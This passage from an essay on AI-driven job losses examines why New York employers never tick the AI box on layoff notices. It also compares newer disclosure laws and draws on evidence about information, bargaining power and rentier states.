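AI may have played a part in very few of these layoffs. If 1% of employers had a truthful reason to tick the box, the chance that none of these 162 did would be about one in five, so a zero would be unremarkable. If the figure were 4.7%, AI's share of all the job cuts Challenger counted between January and November 2025, the chance would be less than one in 2,000. But 4.7% is a share of jobs, and a few large technology companies account for many of those, so the share of employers is probably lower. If the employers answered truthfully, the zero is compatible with up to about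 1.8% of employers having a reason to tick the box.

Other evidence suggests that the number was small. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in 2025, about 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. The survey does not publish individual replies, so firms had less reason to hide anything. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that mass replacement does not show up in the labour data. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, which never produces a layoff notice.

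Most of the notices also came in before AI became the reason that employers cited most often. According to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), that happened in March 2026 and lasted at least until July, so a zero for 2025 is much easier to believe than a zero for the summer of 2026 would be.

The question is also vague. The state never amended its layoff law to include it, so according to National Law Review, employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause or just a contributing one. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the box mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, so even employment lawyers describe it differently. Michael Goldfarb, another employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance.

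Vagueness alone is a poor explanation, though, because people who find a question confusing usually answer it in different ways. Some of the 162 should have said yes by mistake or out of caution. The wording is also broader than AI and should cover a warehouse that installed sorting robots or a bank that closed branches because customers had moved to an app. If the ambiguity mattered, employers must have resolved it in the same direction every time, which suggests that they risked something by saying yes and little by saying no.

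Their choice can be put in the same terms as the earlier model. Let *R* be what a truthful yes would cost the employer, *q* the chance that officials catch a false no, and *F* the penalty if they do. An employer that cares only about money gives the false answer if

*R* > *q* × *F*

Suppose answering yes would cost an employer 200,000 in bad publicity and harder negotiations with a union (*R*), and the penalty for a false no (*F*) is 1 million. If officials catch one false answer in 20 (*q* = 0.05), lying costs 50,000 on average, so the employer lies. Officials would have to catch more than one in five to make honesty cheaper. In New York both *q* and *F* look close to zero, so even a small *R* is enough to make lying cheaper. An official who doubted an answer would have to establish why managers made a decision, and it is unclear what the state could do to an employer that had answered wrongly.

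*R* is the harm the audience would do if it knew, which the earlier model called *a* × *S*. The more leverage workers and customers have, the more an employer gains by hiding the facts, so a disclosure law needs heavier penalties for lying where disclosure would be most useful. When nobody can punish an employer for replacing people with AI, the employer loses nothing by admitting it. If ticked boxes start to appear in New York, AI may be replacing more people, or employers may no longer mind who knows.

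Some evidence suggests that employers currently worry about being seen to replace workers with AI. Axios reports that executives now take care to say that AI is changing how people work and avoid saying that it is replacing them. But fear for its reputation cannot explain why a company leaves the box blank after crediting AI in public, because a tick would reveal little new. Such companies more likely exaggerated to investors, read the question narrowly, or saw no point in ticking the box when nobody verifies the answer.

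The most plausible account is that few large layoffs in New York in the first year had AI as a major cause, and that employers had a strong incentive to answer no when AI's role was unclear. The number of unclear cases is unknown.

### Finding out which explanation is right

The easiest test is to compare each notice with what the company told investors or staff about the same layoff. If many companies credited AI there but left the box on the notice blank, they misled one of the two audiences. The comparison would not show which one, so an inspector would also have to check what happened to the work. The Department of Labor could draw 30 notices at random, interview the dismissed workers and their former managers, and check whether software now does the workers' tasks. Finding no such cases among the 30 would mean that AI was not the cause, while finding ten would mean that employers are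 misreporting.

The state could also give half of the employers, chosen at random, a version of the form that defines automation, gives examples and says that a partial cause counts. If ticks appeared only on that version, the vagueness of the existing form would explain their absence. The department could promise another random group that it would keep their answers confidential, which would remove most of the damage to reputation, and warn a third group that it audits one notice in five. But about 160 employers a year is a small sample to divide in this way. If the true rate is near 1%, the experiment would need many years or several states, so the audit is more practical than this experiment.

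### What the newer rules require

Lawmakers have since written or proposed broader duties. The table compares them with the New York form.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox (since March 2025) | Employers filing a state layoff notice | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which technology | State labour department | 90 days before the layoff |
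| California's SB 951 (signed September 2026) | Employers covered by the state's existing layoff law | That AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Workers and the state, which publishes a quarterly summary | 60 days before, from July 2027 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 (in force since October 2026) | Employers filing layoff notices | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change | Recipients of the layoff notice | With the notice |
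| New York's AI Labor Information Act (passed by the legislature in June 2026) | Listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 staff | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, posts not refilled, and how the business uses and oversees AI | State labour department, which publishes totals | By 1 March each year |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal bill) | Companies and federal agencies | Layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs | US Department of Labor, which publishes a report | Every quarter |

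The California and Connecticut legislatures have fixed one fault of the New York form by writing the duty into law, but their rules still apply only to layoffs large enough to require a notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that SB 951 leaves the thresholds and penalties unchanged. Those penalties are mainly for failing to warn staff in time. An employer that gives 60 days' notice but doesn't mention AI has met the law's original purpose, and someone would have to prove that AI caused the layoffs to show that the employer had broken the new requirement. Giella describes no fine for a wrong answer in Connecticut's act or in the federal bill.

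The AI Labor Information Act sets a fine of $500 a day for companies that fail to report, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). That is $182,500 a year, which is serious for a business with 60 employees but trivial for a bank. Either can avoid the fine by submitting a form full of zeros. Fining companies for not reporting makes more of them file, but they have a reason to be accurate only if false answers are also fined and there is some chance of an audit. A separate New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would go further. According to National Law Review, it would make employers describe the tasks they are automating and name the supplier of the AI, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations.

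### Who wants these laws and who opposes them

Sponsors argue mainly that governments cannot respond to a change they cannot see. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce the federal bill in the House, says in Giella's article that nobody knows when, how or how far AI will transform the workforce. In New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson say that yearly data would show where the state should pay for retraining. Totals by industry would be enough for this purpose, without shaming any employer, but companies would have to answer accurately. If most companies report zero, opponents of further regulation could cite the official figures as proof that AI eliminates no jobs, which would leave workers worse off than if the state had published nothing.

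Employers reply that they cannot answer accurately. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* argues that companies cannot separate the effect of AI from those of restructuring, market shifts and the wider economy. It also opposes a clause that lets the labour department add reporting requirements at its discretion.

It is hard to work out how many job losses are due to AI. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers. Its business shrinks by a fifth, and in the same year it buys software that does 30% of the handling. It now needs 56 people, so 44 jobs go. AI would have removed 30 jobs if business had held up, but it removes only 24 of the 80 left after the fall in business. If the insurer must count every job lost even partly because of AI, it could defend an answer of 44. A legislature can choose one of these methods and write it into the rules. None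 of them gives zero, so the difficulty justifies distrusting precise numbers but not letting companies leave the form blank. Companies also seem able to make such estimates when they tell investors how much AI will save them.

Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, suggested that the labour department could simply survey employers. If the survey were confidential, companies would have much less reason to lie, and economists could learn more from it than from a public register that companies fill in defensively. But workers would learn nothing about their own employer, so they could not use the survey to put pressure on anyone.

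Groups must already have leverage to get any of these laws passed. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951. In New York, the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters campaigned for the AI Labor Information Act, and Hinchey says unions were instrumental in getting it through the legislature. Union members make up a far larger share of workers in California, Connecticut and New York than in the country as a whole. Democrats also govern all three states, so union strength may not be the only cause, as in Johnson's comparison of workplaces.

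Employers have leverage too. The New York bill passed by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, but in early September its supporters were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* says that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business. On 20 November she vetoed one that would have made AI services warn users that answers may be wrong. It had passed almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She said it might violate free-speech protections, as the trade groups had also argued, so it is unclear whether lobbying decided the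 matter. If she vetoed the labour bill as well, its supporters would need two thirds of each house to override her, which they had in the Assembly but not in the Senate.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

A company can replace much of its workforce with AI without dismissing anybody. If a company with 1,000 employees loses a tenth of its staff each year and refills none of the posts, it has 729 employees after three years. It sends no layoff notices, so the New York checkbox and the California and Connecticut laws do not capture the reduction. Procter & Gamble could in this way cut a workforce by a quarter in four years if about 7% of the staff left each year. Layoff notices also do not show the fall in hiring of young people, which is the best evidence so far that AI is eliminating jobs.

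The AI Labor Information Act would cover posts that a business chose not to refill because of AI, and hours it cut. That is a large improvement, but it would still miss jobs that were never created. A software company that doubles its sales with the same staff has left no post empty, even if it would have hired 200 people ten years ago. The bill would also miss lost freelance work. Borrello asked in the Senate debate whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement, instead of hiring someone, would count. He meant to show that the bill was confusing, but he also described how an illustrator or copywriter loses work without appearing in an employer's figures.

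Job counts also don't record who makes decisions. An insurer might let software make the final decision on claims and keep all its claims handlers to answer the telephone. No one would lose a job or working hours, but the handlers could no longer approve payments, and a strike by them would no longer stop the insurer from settling claims. Of the rules in the table, the AI Labor Information Act comes closest to covering such a change. According to National Law Review, it would require businesses to describe the tasks that AI performs. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026) also lists human oversight and how often and for how long businesses use AI among the required disclosures.

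However, the handlers would not see their own employer's answers, because the labour department would publish only totals by industry, region and size of business. The handlers might learn from these that insurers in western New York rely heavily on AI. Under California's law, workers do learn about their own employer, but only from the notice that ends their jobs, when they have about 60 days of work left to withhold.

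## Whether information can create bargaining power

The sceptic's fourth premise is that even a perfect disclosure law would give workers no new leverage to replace what AI had taken away. For example, an insurer's claims handlers might learn exactly how far their employer relied on AI, years before it could do without them. If any strike they called was bound to fail, this knowledge plainly wouldn't give them leverage. But people also settle for less than they could get because they don't know what they could get, and telling them might strengthen their bargaining position.

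Information could create bargaining power in three ways. It may reveal an entitlement that people did not know they could claim, such as a minimum wage or a ration of cheap rice. It may reveal a better outside option (what they would get if the bargain failed), such as a higher-paid job elsewhere. Or it may let people act together when none of them would dare to act alone.

### A bargain over pay

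Economists often treat pay as the result of a bargain. In the standard version, which Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018) set out in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, a worker gets her outside option plus a share of the surplus, which is what the two sides gain by dealing with each other:

*pay* = *outside option* + *share* × (*value of the work* − *outside option*)

Suppose an hour of a claims handler's work is worth 30 to the insurer that employs her, and she could earn 20 elsewhere. The surplus is 10. If she gets a tenth of it, which is roughly the share that Jäger and colleagues infer from earlier research, her hourly pay is 20 + 0.1 × 10, or 21.

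If she discovers that another insurer would pay her 22, her outside option rises and her pay becomes 22 + 0.1 × 8, or 22.80. If she and her colleagues bargain together, they may get a larger share, because losing all of them at once would hurt the insurer more. Without the other insurer's offer, doubling her share to 0.2 would raise her pay from 21 to 22. An entitlement sets a minimum for her pay, so if she learns of a legal minimum of 24 and somebody enforces it, she gets 24.

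AI reduces how much the insurer needs her, and none of this information changes that. If software can do the same work for 23 an hour, the insurer will not pay her more than 23. The surplus falls from 10 to 3 and her pay from 21 to 20.30, and if she insists on the legal minimum of 24, she loses the job. If the software costs 19, no wage would suit both sides. News of the job at 22 would then still help her leave but not bargain, and that job may disappear too if the other insurer buys the same software.

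The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that employers negotiate with individuals, and Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, found that most of the 772 German firms they surveyed were willing to. But one of the formula's predictions failed badly in Austria, which changed its unemployment benefits four times between 1976 and 2001 in ways that favoured some workers over others. The formula predicted that pay would rise by about 39 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. Jäger and colleagues found that it rose by less than one cent.

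Pay did not respond to unemployment benefits even among people just hired out of unemployment. These people would have had few rival offers, so the lack of response may not be explained by workers bargaining with rival offers instead of benefits. Jäger and colleagues think another explanation is promising, in which each side threatens only to drag out the negotiation, not to walk away for good. A worker's strength then depends on how much the employer loses from a delay, which is little if AI keeps the work going.

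### News of better jobs

Many workers misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to move to another employer, then compared the answers with the pay changes of coworkers who had left and spent time unemployed. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% expected it to change by about 1%. They seemed to assume that other employers paid much the same as their own, which made people at low-paying firms too pessimistic. Workers at a firm about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points.

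In an online experiment, the researchers then told a randomly chosen group what similar workers earned. For every 10 points by which people raised their estimate of outside pay, their reported chance of quitting rose by 2.6 points. The researchers calculate that correcting workers' mistaken estimates at those low-paying firms would increase quits by about 11%. These results rest on intentions people stated at the end of a survey, and the researchers did not track who left.

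Information can add leverage when workers wrongly assume that other employers pay about the same as their own. If an employer pays badly because its staff think they have nowhere better to go, it must pay more or lose them once they learn otherwise. This works only if better jobs exist. The same mistake can lead a worker at a high-paying firm to overestimate what she could get by leaving. If AI has cut what other employers will pay, accurate information would give her reason to ask for less.

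### Cards for subsidised rice

The best evidence that information can strengthen poor people's position comes from Indonesia. Its Raskin programme ("Rice for the Poor") entitled 17.5 million low-income households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Village officials distributed the rice with little supervision. Eligible households got 5.3 kilograms on average and paid 42% more than the official price, and only 30% of them knew they were on the official list. J-PAL's *Empowering citizens with information* reports that in 2012 the government was considering sending them identification cards and asked for evidence before doing so nationwide.

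In *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (2018), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to test the cards in 572 villages. In 378 of them, chosen at random, the government mailed eligible households a card showing that they could buy 15 kilograms a month. In the other 194, it sent the rules and the list of eligible households only to the village government, as before. In about half of the card villages, it also had a visiting facilitator publicize the information by putting up posters with the list in each neighbourhood and having an announcement played over the mosque loudspeaker.

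| Villages | Monthly subsidy per eligible household (rupiah) | Share of full entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| No cards | 28,605 | 32% |
| Cards only | 33,444 | 38% |
| Cards and public posting | 38,271 | 43% |

Across all the card villages, the subsidy rose by 26%, with a standard error of 5 points. Public posting doubled the gain, from 4,839 rupiah to 9,666. The difference has a standard error of about 2,000, so posting very probably helped, but its effect may have been much smaller or larger than this. Ineligible households received no less than before. The extra rice came from what had been lost before reaching households, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the cards cut those losses by 33% to 58%. A smaller gain remained 18 months later.

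The cards worked by informing households rather than officials. In some villages the government mailed cards only to about the poorest third of eligible households, although the village head had the full list. Households with cards gained as much as cardholders elsewhere, but their neighbours who were entitled to the rice and had no card saw no detectable gain. An experiment with news of a gas discovery in Mozambique also had different results when only local leaders were told.

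Villagers also appear to have bargained. Village leaders reported protests in 11% of the villages without cards and 18% of those with them. Households whose cards showed the official price received more rice than households whose cards left it out, but they did not pay noticeably less for it. Officials may have handed out more rice to quiet angry villagers, since officials who feared an inspection would have corrected the price. One village head said he asked a meeting every year to approve his plan for sharing out the rice. After the cards arrived, the eligible households refused, and he had to give them all 15 kilograms.

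### What a complaint is worth

The villagers had little that the village head needed, so their gain looks like a counterexample to the fourth premise. Banerjee and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which the head offers each household some rice, and the household can take it or complain to a higher authority. The head loses money and votes when households complain, so he offers about as much as he thinks the household expects to get by complaining.

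Suppose complaining costs a villager the equivalent of 10,000 rupiah in time and ill will, and the full subsidy is worth 89,000. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she is eligible, and officials uphold every valid complaint, she expects to gain 0.3 × 89,000 − 10,000, or 16,700, from complaining. The village head can keep her from complaining by giving her that much. A card that makes her certain she is eligible raises the amount to 79,000. But if officials uphold only one valid complaint in ten, she expects to win 8,900 even when she is certain, which is less than the complaint costs. The card then doesn't help her, and she accepts whatever the head offers.

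In the real villages, the head could not tell what each household believed, so he sometimes offered too little and the household protested. The government also worried that the cards might backfire. A head who expects complaints to cost him the next election might steal more while he can. Banerjee and colleagues show that this is possible in theory but found no sign of it.

The right was much harder to deliver in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. A 2005 law promises every rural household in India 100 days of paid work a year and requires the state government to pay an allowance if it doesn't offer work within 15 days. For *Testing information constraints on India's largest antipoverty program*, Ravallion, van de Walle and colleagues made an entertaining film about these rights. They showed it in 40 randomly chosen villages and kept 110 for comparison, according to one researcher's account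 for the World Bank. Before the film, men could answer an average of 4 of 12 questions about the scheme and women 2.5. Scores rose significantly afterwards, but the scheme did not work better on average. Illiterate people already on the scheme earned more, and villagers thought more highly of it, but people who had wanted work and been unable to get it still could not.

Dutta, Murgai and colleagues (2014), in *Right to Work?*, point to Bihar's poor capacity to run projects and its weak financial management. In Indonesia the rice had already been bought and shipped, so a village head could satisfy people by letting more of it reach them, whereas officials in Bihar had to plan projects, organise the work and get the money released. The comparison is loose, because a card with one's name on it is also more useful in an argument than the memory of a film. Still, people in Bihar learned their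 rights but mostly did not get what the law had promised them.

### Pay that everyone can see

Information can also help the other side in a bargain. Lawmakers usually expect pay transparency to help workers, since a woman who learns that a colleague earns more for the same job can ask for equal pay. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2021) argues that transparency also makes employers bargain harder.

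Suppose a company has ten designers, each of whom earns 50,000 and brings in 60,000. One of them has an offer elsewhere and asks for 55,000. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the company 5,000 and losing her costs it 10,000, so it agrees. If her colleagues will see the raise and demand the same, agreeing costs 50,000, so the company lets her go. She has good reason to believe her manager if he says he would have to give everyone else a raise too, and she may foresee this and not ask. When pay is visible, new recruits also ask for less at first, because they expect to learn soon what others earn and renegotiate.

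Between 2004 and 2016, 13 American states made it illegal for employers to punish workers for discussing pay. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson compared the change in private-sector pay after each law with the change in states that had not yet passed one. Pay in the two groups of states had moved in step for the six years before. One year after a law, pay was 2.2% lower than it would otherwise have been, and by the third year it was 2.7% lower. Employers probably gave smaller raises rather than cutting anyone's pay. Changes in who had a job account for less than a third of the fall.

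Most employers try to keep pay secret, which is puzzling if transparency saves them money. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson argue that an employer cannot credibly promise openness. Once recruits have accepted modest pay, the employer gains by hiding what their colleagues earn, so recruits ignore the promise. A law requiring openness makes it credible. But managers may keep pay secret simply because they fear resentful staff.

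Pay fell by 3.2% on average among workers with a four-year degree and by 1.0% among those without, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the third year, pay had fallen by 3.4% in the less unionised half of occupations and by 1.5% in the more unionised half, where the fall was again not clearly different from zero. The dividing line was a membership rate of only 7%, so even the more unionised half included occupations with few union members. But a comparison of nine studies from five countries shows the same pattern over a much wider range of union strength, with little or no effect on pay where collective agreements cover nearly everyone.

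In Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model, transparency lowers pay only for workers who can bargain individually. A cleaner with a take-it-or-leave-it job offer cannot, and neither can a member of a powerful union that negotiates one rate for all. Graduates, who had been able to negotiate for themselves, lost the most. For workers without degrees, the results show no average gain and do not rule out a loss of up to 2.7%. This evidence does not show that transparency hurts weak workers and that unions protect them.

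Unions did not turn the information into higher pay either. At most, they were associated with a smaller loss, and unionised occupations differ from others in many ways that might explain this. In Johnson's study of safety press releases, by contrast, strong unions were associated with real improvements. Average pay can also fall while the worst-paid workers gain. Six of the nine studies found that the gender pay gap narrowed, so a woman whose employer had underpaid her may well have benefited from a law that lowered pay overall.

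The same mechanism could operate in disputes over AI. An insurer might privately promise its 20 fraud investigators, who are hard to do without, that it will not replace them for five years. If it had to publish the promise, 300 claims handlers would ask for one too, and the insurer might then refuse everybody. The investigators, the only group with any leverage, would lose their protection, and the claims handlers would gain nothing. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to be careful about forcing employers to publish individual deals.

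### Forty people who will act only together

Workers who fail individually may succeed as a group, but each has to know that the others will join in. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* describes protests as a problem of this kind. Each person wants to take part only if enough others do, so each must receive the message and also know that the others have received it.

Philosophers call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this but think that nobody else does. Once one student announces it to the class, every student knows that the others know it too.

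Suppose 100 workers want their employer to drop a new shift pattern, and dropping it would cost the employer 1.5 million. The employer can dismiss a few people who refuse to work the shifts, but not 40, so a worker is safe in refusing only if at least 39 others refuse too. If each worker gets a private letter explaining the grievance, all 100 may agree with it and still turn up for work, because none of them knows what the others have read or will do. If a speaker reads the letter out at a meeting and 40 people raise their hands to refuse, each of them can see that enough others are willing. If each refusal costs the employer 50,000, 40 refusals cost it 2 million, which is more than the cost of dropping the shift pattern, so it gives in.

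The workers have gained nothing new to withhold. They had the power to impose the same cost the day before, but they could not use it without knowing about each other. In this sense information did create usable leverage, and the sceptic's fourth premise is wrong as worded.

Now suppose AI can cover most of the work, so each worker who refuses costs the employer only 5,000. If all 100 refuse, the employer loses 500,000 and keeps the new shifts. Publicizing the refusal more widely cannot help, because every worker has already joined. The workers would need allies who could cost the employer another million.

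Forty people are enough to win if each refusal costs the employer more than 37,500. Below that, publicity has to bring out more people. At 20,000 per refusal, for example, 40 people impose only 800,000 and fail, but 76 impose 1.52 million and win. At 15,000 or less, not even all 100 can win. By lowering the cost of each refusal, a modest advance in AI can therefore make common knowledge more valuable to the workers, but a larger one makes it useless. AI may also let the employer dismiss 40 people as easily as it once dismissed ten, in which case refusing would become unsafe well before the workers lost any chance of winning.

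Common knowledge does not guarantee action either, because people may still hold back when they see nobody else acting. In the Indonesian villages with posters and loudspeakers, people were more likely to believe that others had seen the list. Each card that reached a household also seemed to bring it more rice in those villages, though the evidence for this is weaker. But in the Metaketa I trials, giving voters bad news about politicians in public did not lead them to punish anyone.

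Workers would learn from figures on AI delegation how much a strike would cost their employer. The employer has a strong incentive to exaggerate how easily it could manage without them. If workers believe that each refusal to work would cost the employer only 5,000, and audited figures then show that software still fails at half the work, they may discover that they can win. If the figures show that the employer was telling the truth, the few who had been willing to refuse will probably change their minds.

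### Who enforces an entitlement

A defender of disclosure can object that this analysis of bargaining power leaves out rights and legitimacy. People obey laws and courts even when the person making a claim has nothing to withhold, and information helps that person learn which law to invoke. A villager who wanted more rice could rely on her government card and did not have to be useful to the village head.

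A legal right helps workers only as far as someone with power will enforce it. American workers have had a federal right to discuss their pay since 1935, but the law is vague and imposes no punitive damages on employers who violate it. In 2010, 33% of private-sector employees in states that were about to pass their own laws said their employer forbade them to discuss pay. The new state laws added fines or damages, and nearly all let workers sue. By 2017 and 2018, the figure in those states had fallen to 10%, while in the remaining states it fell only from 24% to 19%. The right protected workers much better once employers faced substantial financial penalties for violating it, though publicity about the new laws may also have helped.

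In about 70% of the sampled villages, the Indonesian village heads had to win elections. They also faced pressure from the central government, which owned the rice and did not want it stolen. In Bihar, much of the duty to provide work fell on the same state government that was failing to provide it. A villager could in principle go to court, but that costs far more than the 10,000 rupiah in the example.

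Chwe treats legitimacy, or support for an authority, as another case where people do what they expect others to do. A minister obeys a court partly because she expects civil servants and the police to side with it. If everyone learns at once that the government has defied a ruling, thousands of officials might refuse its orders together, when none would have done so alone. Publicity could then create a lot of leverage where there was little. But that leverage depends on officials doing the government's work. If software writes the letters, stops the payments and identifies the protesters, the officials' refusal would harm the government as little as a refusal by workers whose jobs AI can do.

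The sceptic can therefore no longer claim that information never adds leverage, but can still argue that it does so only by helping people use power that the affected group, or someone willing to act for it, already has. For people whom AI replaces, much depends on the state, which can make employers honour notice periods and severance pay, and can create stronger rights, such as an income that does not depend on a job. Disclosure would help people claim these, as the cards helped Indonesian households claim rice. Indonesia's government had a reason to send the cards, because it had to win elections and the rice was meant for 17.5 million households. A government that could fund itself without its citizens and safely ignore their votes would have less reason to send them or to listen to complaints.

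## Evidence from states that do not depend on their citizens' taxes

Some governments already fund themselves largely without taxing their people. Kuwait has no personal income tax and gets most of its revenue from oil, which takes few workers to extract. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by AI companies to resemble rentier states like Kuwait. If publicity has made rentier governments behave better, the sceptic is probably too pessimistic about transparency.

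### Why oil money might weaken citizens

The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the term to Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani built a theory on it in their 1987 book *The Rentier State*. Beblawi's definition has four conditions:

- Rent, meaning income from owning something scarce such as an oil field, dominates the economy.
- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people help to generate it, while most people merely distribute or spend it.
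- The government is its main recipient.

Luciani contrasted "allocation states", which hand out income from abroad, with "production states", which must tax what their people produce. He counted a country as an allocation state if it got more than 40% of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and its government spent a large share of national income.

A government that needs taxes has to keep people willing to pay them. Suppose it spends 100 billion a year and raises 80 billion of that in taxes. If anger about corruption leads citizens to hide a tenth of what they owe, the government loses 8 billion. If oil instead brings in 90 billion and taxes only 10 billion, the government loses 1 billion from the same rate of evasion.

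In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that rulers use oil money to keep taxes low, hand out favours and pay for larger security forces. Oil can also make a country rich without moving people into the kinds of schooling and work that help them organise.

Comparisons between countries with and without oil can mislead, because some countries were authoritarian before they found it. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and concluded in 2011 that resource income does not cause authoritarian rule. Michael Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the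 1970s. After that, oil did seem to help autocrats stay in power. The reply is persuasive, since a ruler cannot fund a government with money that a foreign company keeps, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence from a limited number of countries.

Governments with windfalls do not always tax less. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares Indonesian districts that began to receive resource revenue after a 1999 reform with neighbouring districts that did not. The districts that received the revenue spent more but did not cut local taxes. But they had little power to set taxes, so a national government might respond differently.

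Kuwait's history supports both sides. For decades its citizens elected an assembly that questioned ministers and drove some of them from office, although the voters paid no income tax. In May 2024 the emir suspended the assembly for up to four years without putting his oil revenue at risk.

### Whether people guard money they did not pay in

Rentier theory concerns citizens as well as governments. People may watch tax money closely because it used to be theirs, and care less about oil money they never had. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested this in Blora, a district in Central Java that is funded mainly by national government transfers and expected large oil and gas revenues.

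In the three months before an election for district head in 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. They paid half of them 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part, then collected 4,000 of it as a simulated tax for the district government. The other half received 10,000 rupiah and paid no tax, so everyone kept the same amount. The canvassers told the taxed group how much of the district's budget came from taxes, and the untaxed group how much came from transfers and natural resources.

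Canvassers also showed half of each group how the district spent its budget, while the other half heard unrelated facts about Blora. Only about 30% of the budget went directly on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most people had thought.

Everyone then got a postcard to send to the district government, saying either that they were satisfied or that it should do a better job. The walk to post it took about ten minutes on average. To measure pressure on the government, Paler scored each critical card as 1, each satisfied card as −1 and each unposted card as 0. The full results are in her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012).

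| | Untaxed | Taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the budget | 76% | 81% |
| Posted the card | 79% | 78% |
| Average score without spending information | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Average score with spending information | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The tax made people somewhat more eager to monitor the budget. It also made those who knew nothing about spending somewhat more critical. Learning how the district spent its money raised the untaxed group's score by 0.07 but barely changed the taxed group's. People were just as ready to object to waste when the money had come from oil and transfers. This suggests that disclosure can replace some of the vigilance that taxes create.

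The effects are small, and the artificial tax took money that a stranger had given participants minutes earlier. Also, 93% of participants came from households that had paid some real tax in the past year, so the untaxed group did not think like people who have never paid any. Other researchers who re-ran the analysis on Paler's data reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*.

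Experiments in Africa cast doubt on whether citizens monitor tax money more closely than other public money. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) reports identical trials with representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. About half of the participants took some action to monitor public money, whether it came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Members of parliament saw no difference between the three sources either. One possible reason is that many people pay mainly value-added tax, which shops include in their prices. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) find that taxes strengthen accountability mainly when people pay them directly and can see them. Another possible reason is that people already regard oil as theirs. *Owning It* reports further experiments in both countries, in which people who felt more strongly that public money belonged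 to them demanded more from the government, wherever the money came from.

So citizens of rentier states probably still care about how their governments spend. But none of these experiments tested whether a government could ignore its citizens. They measured *a*, the share of people who act in the earlier model, while the sceptic is mainly worried about *S*, how much their action harms the government. Blora's district head had to face voters within months, so a pile of critical postcards could worry him, but an emir could ignore them.

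### Publishing what oil companies pay

The main attempt to use disclosure in these countries is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2002 and 2003 with strong British support. Oil, gas and mining companies in a member country report the taxes, royalties and fees they paid the government. The government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the figures. If a company reports paying 100 million and the government reports receiving 92 million, somebody has to explain the missing 8 million. In Nigeria this kind of reporting exposed nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties.

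Fenton Villar (2021), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, explains that a group of officials, company representatives and campaigners oversees the reporting in each country. Staff at the EITI's international secretariat then review the group's evidence, mostly through documents and remote meetings, and visit the country only in exceptional cases. The EITI's board decides whether the country complies. By 2020, 55 countries had joined and the initiative had helped disclose more than $3 trillion in revenue. Countries took 17 months on average from a public promise to formal candidacy, and another four years to comply fully.

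For years, reports under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) covered what governments received but not what they did with it, so a citizen could learn how much the treasury had received from oil but not whether any of it reached a school. Since 2016 the EITI has also asked for information on how governments distribute revenue and who ultimately owns the companies, and it has since added new contracts. Critics also complain that governments can choose friendly campaigners for the national group that oversees the reporting, or invite campaigners too late to affect the agenda, and that most citizens cannot understand the technical reports.

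The EITI has been most successful at improving disclosure. *Which Transparency Matters?*, which covers 2006 to 2013, found an immediate improvement in members' overall data. The EITI's effect on corruption is much harder to measure because countries choose whether to join. An early comparison found more perceived corruption in member countries than elsewhere, but corrupt countries may have had more reason to join.

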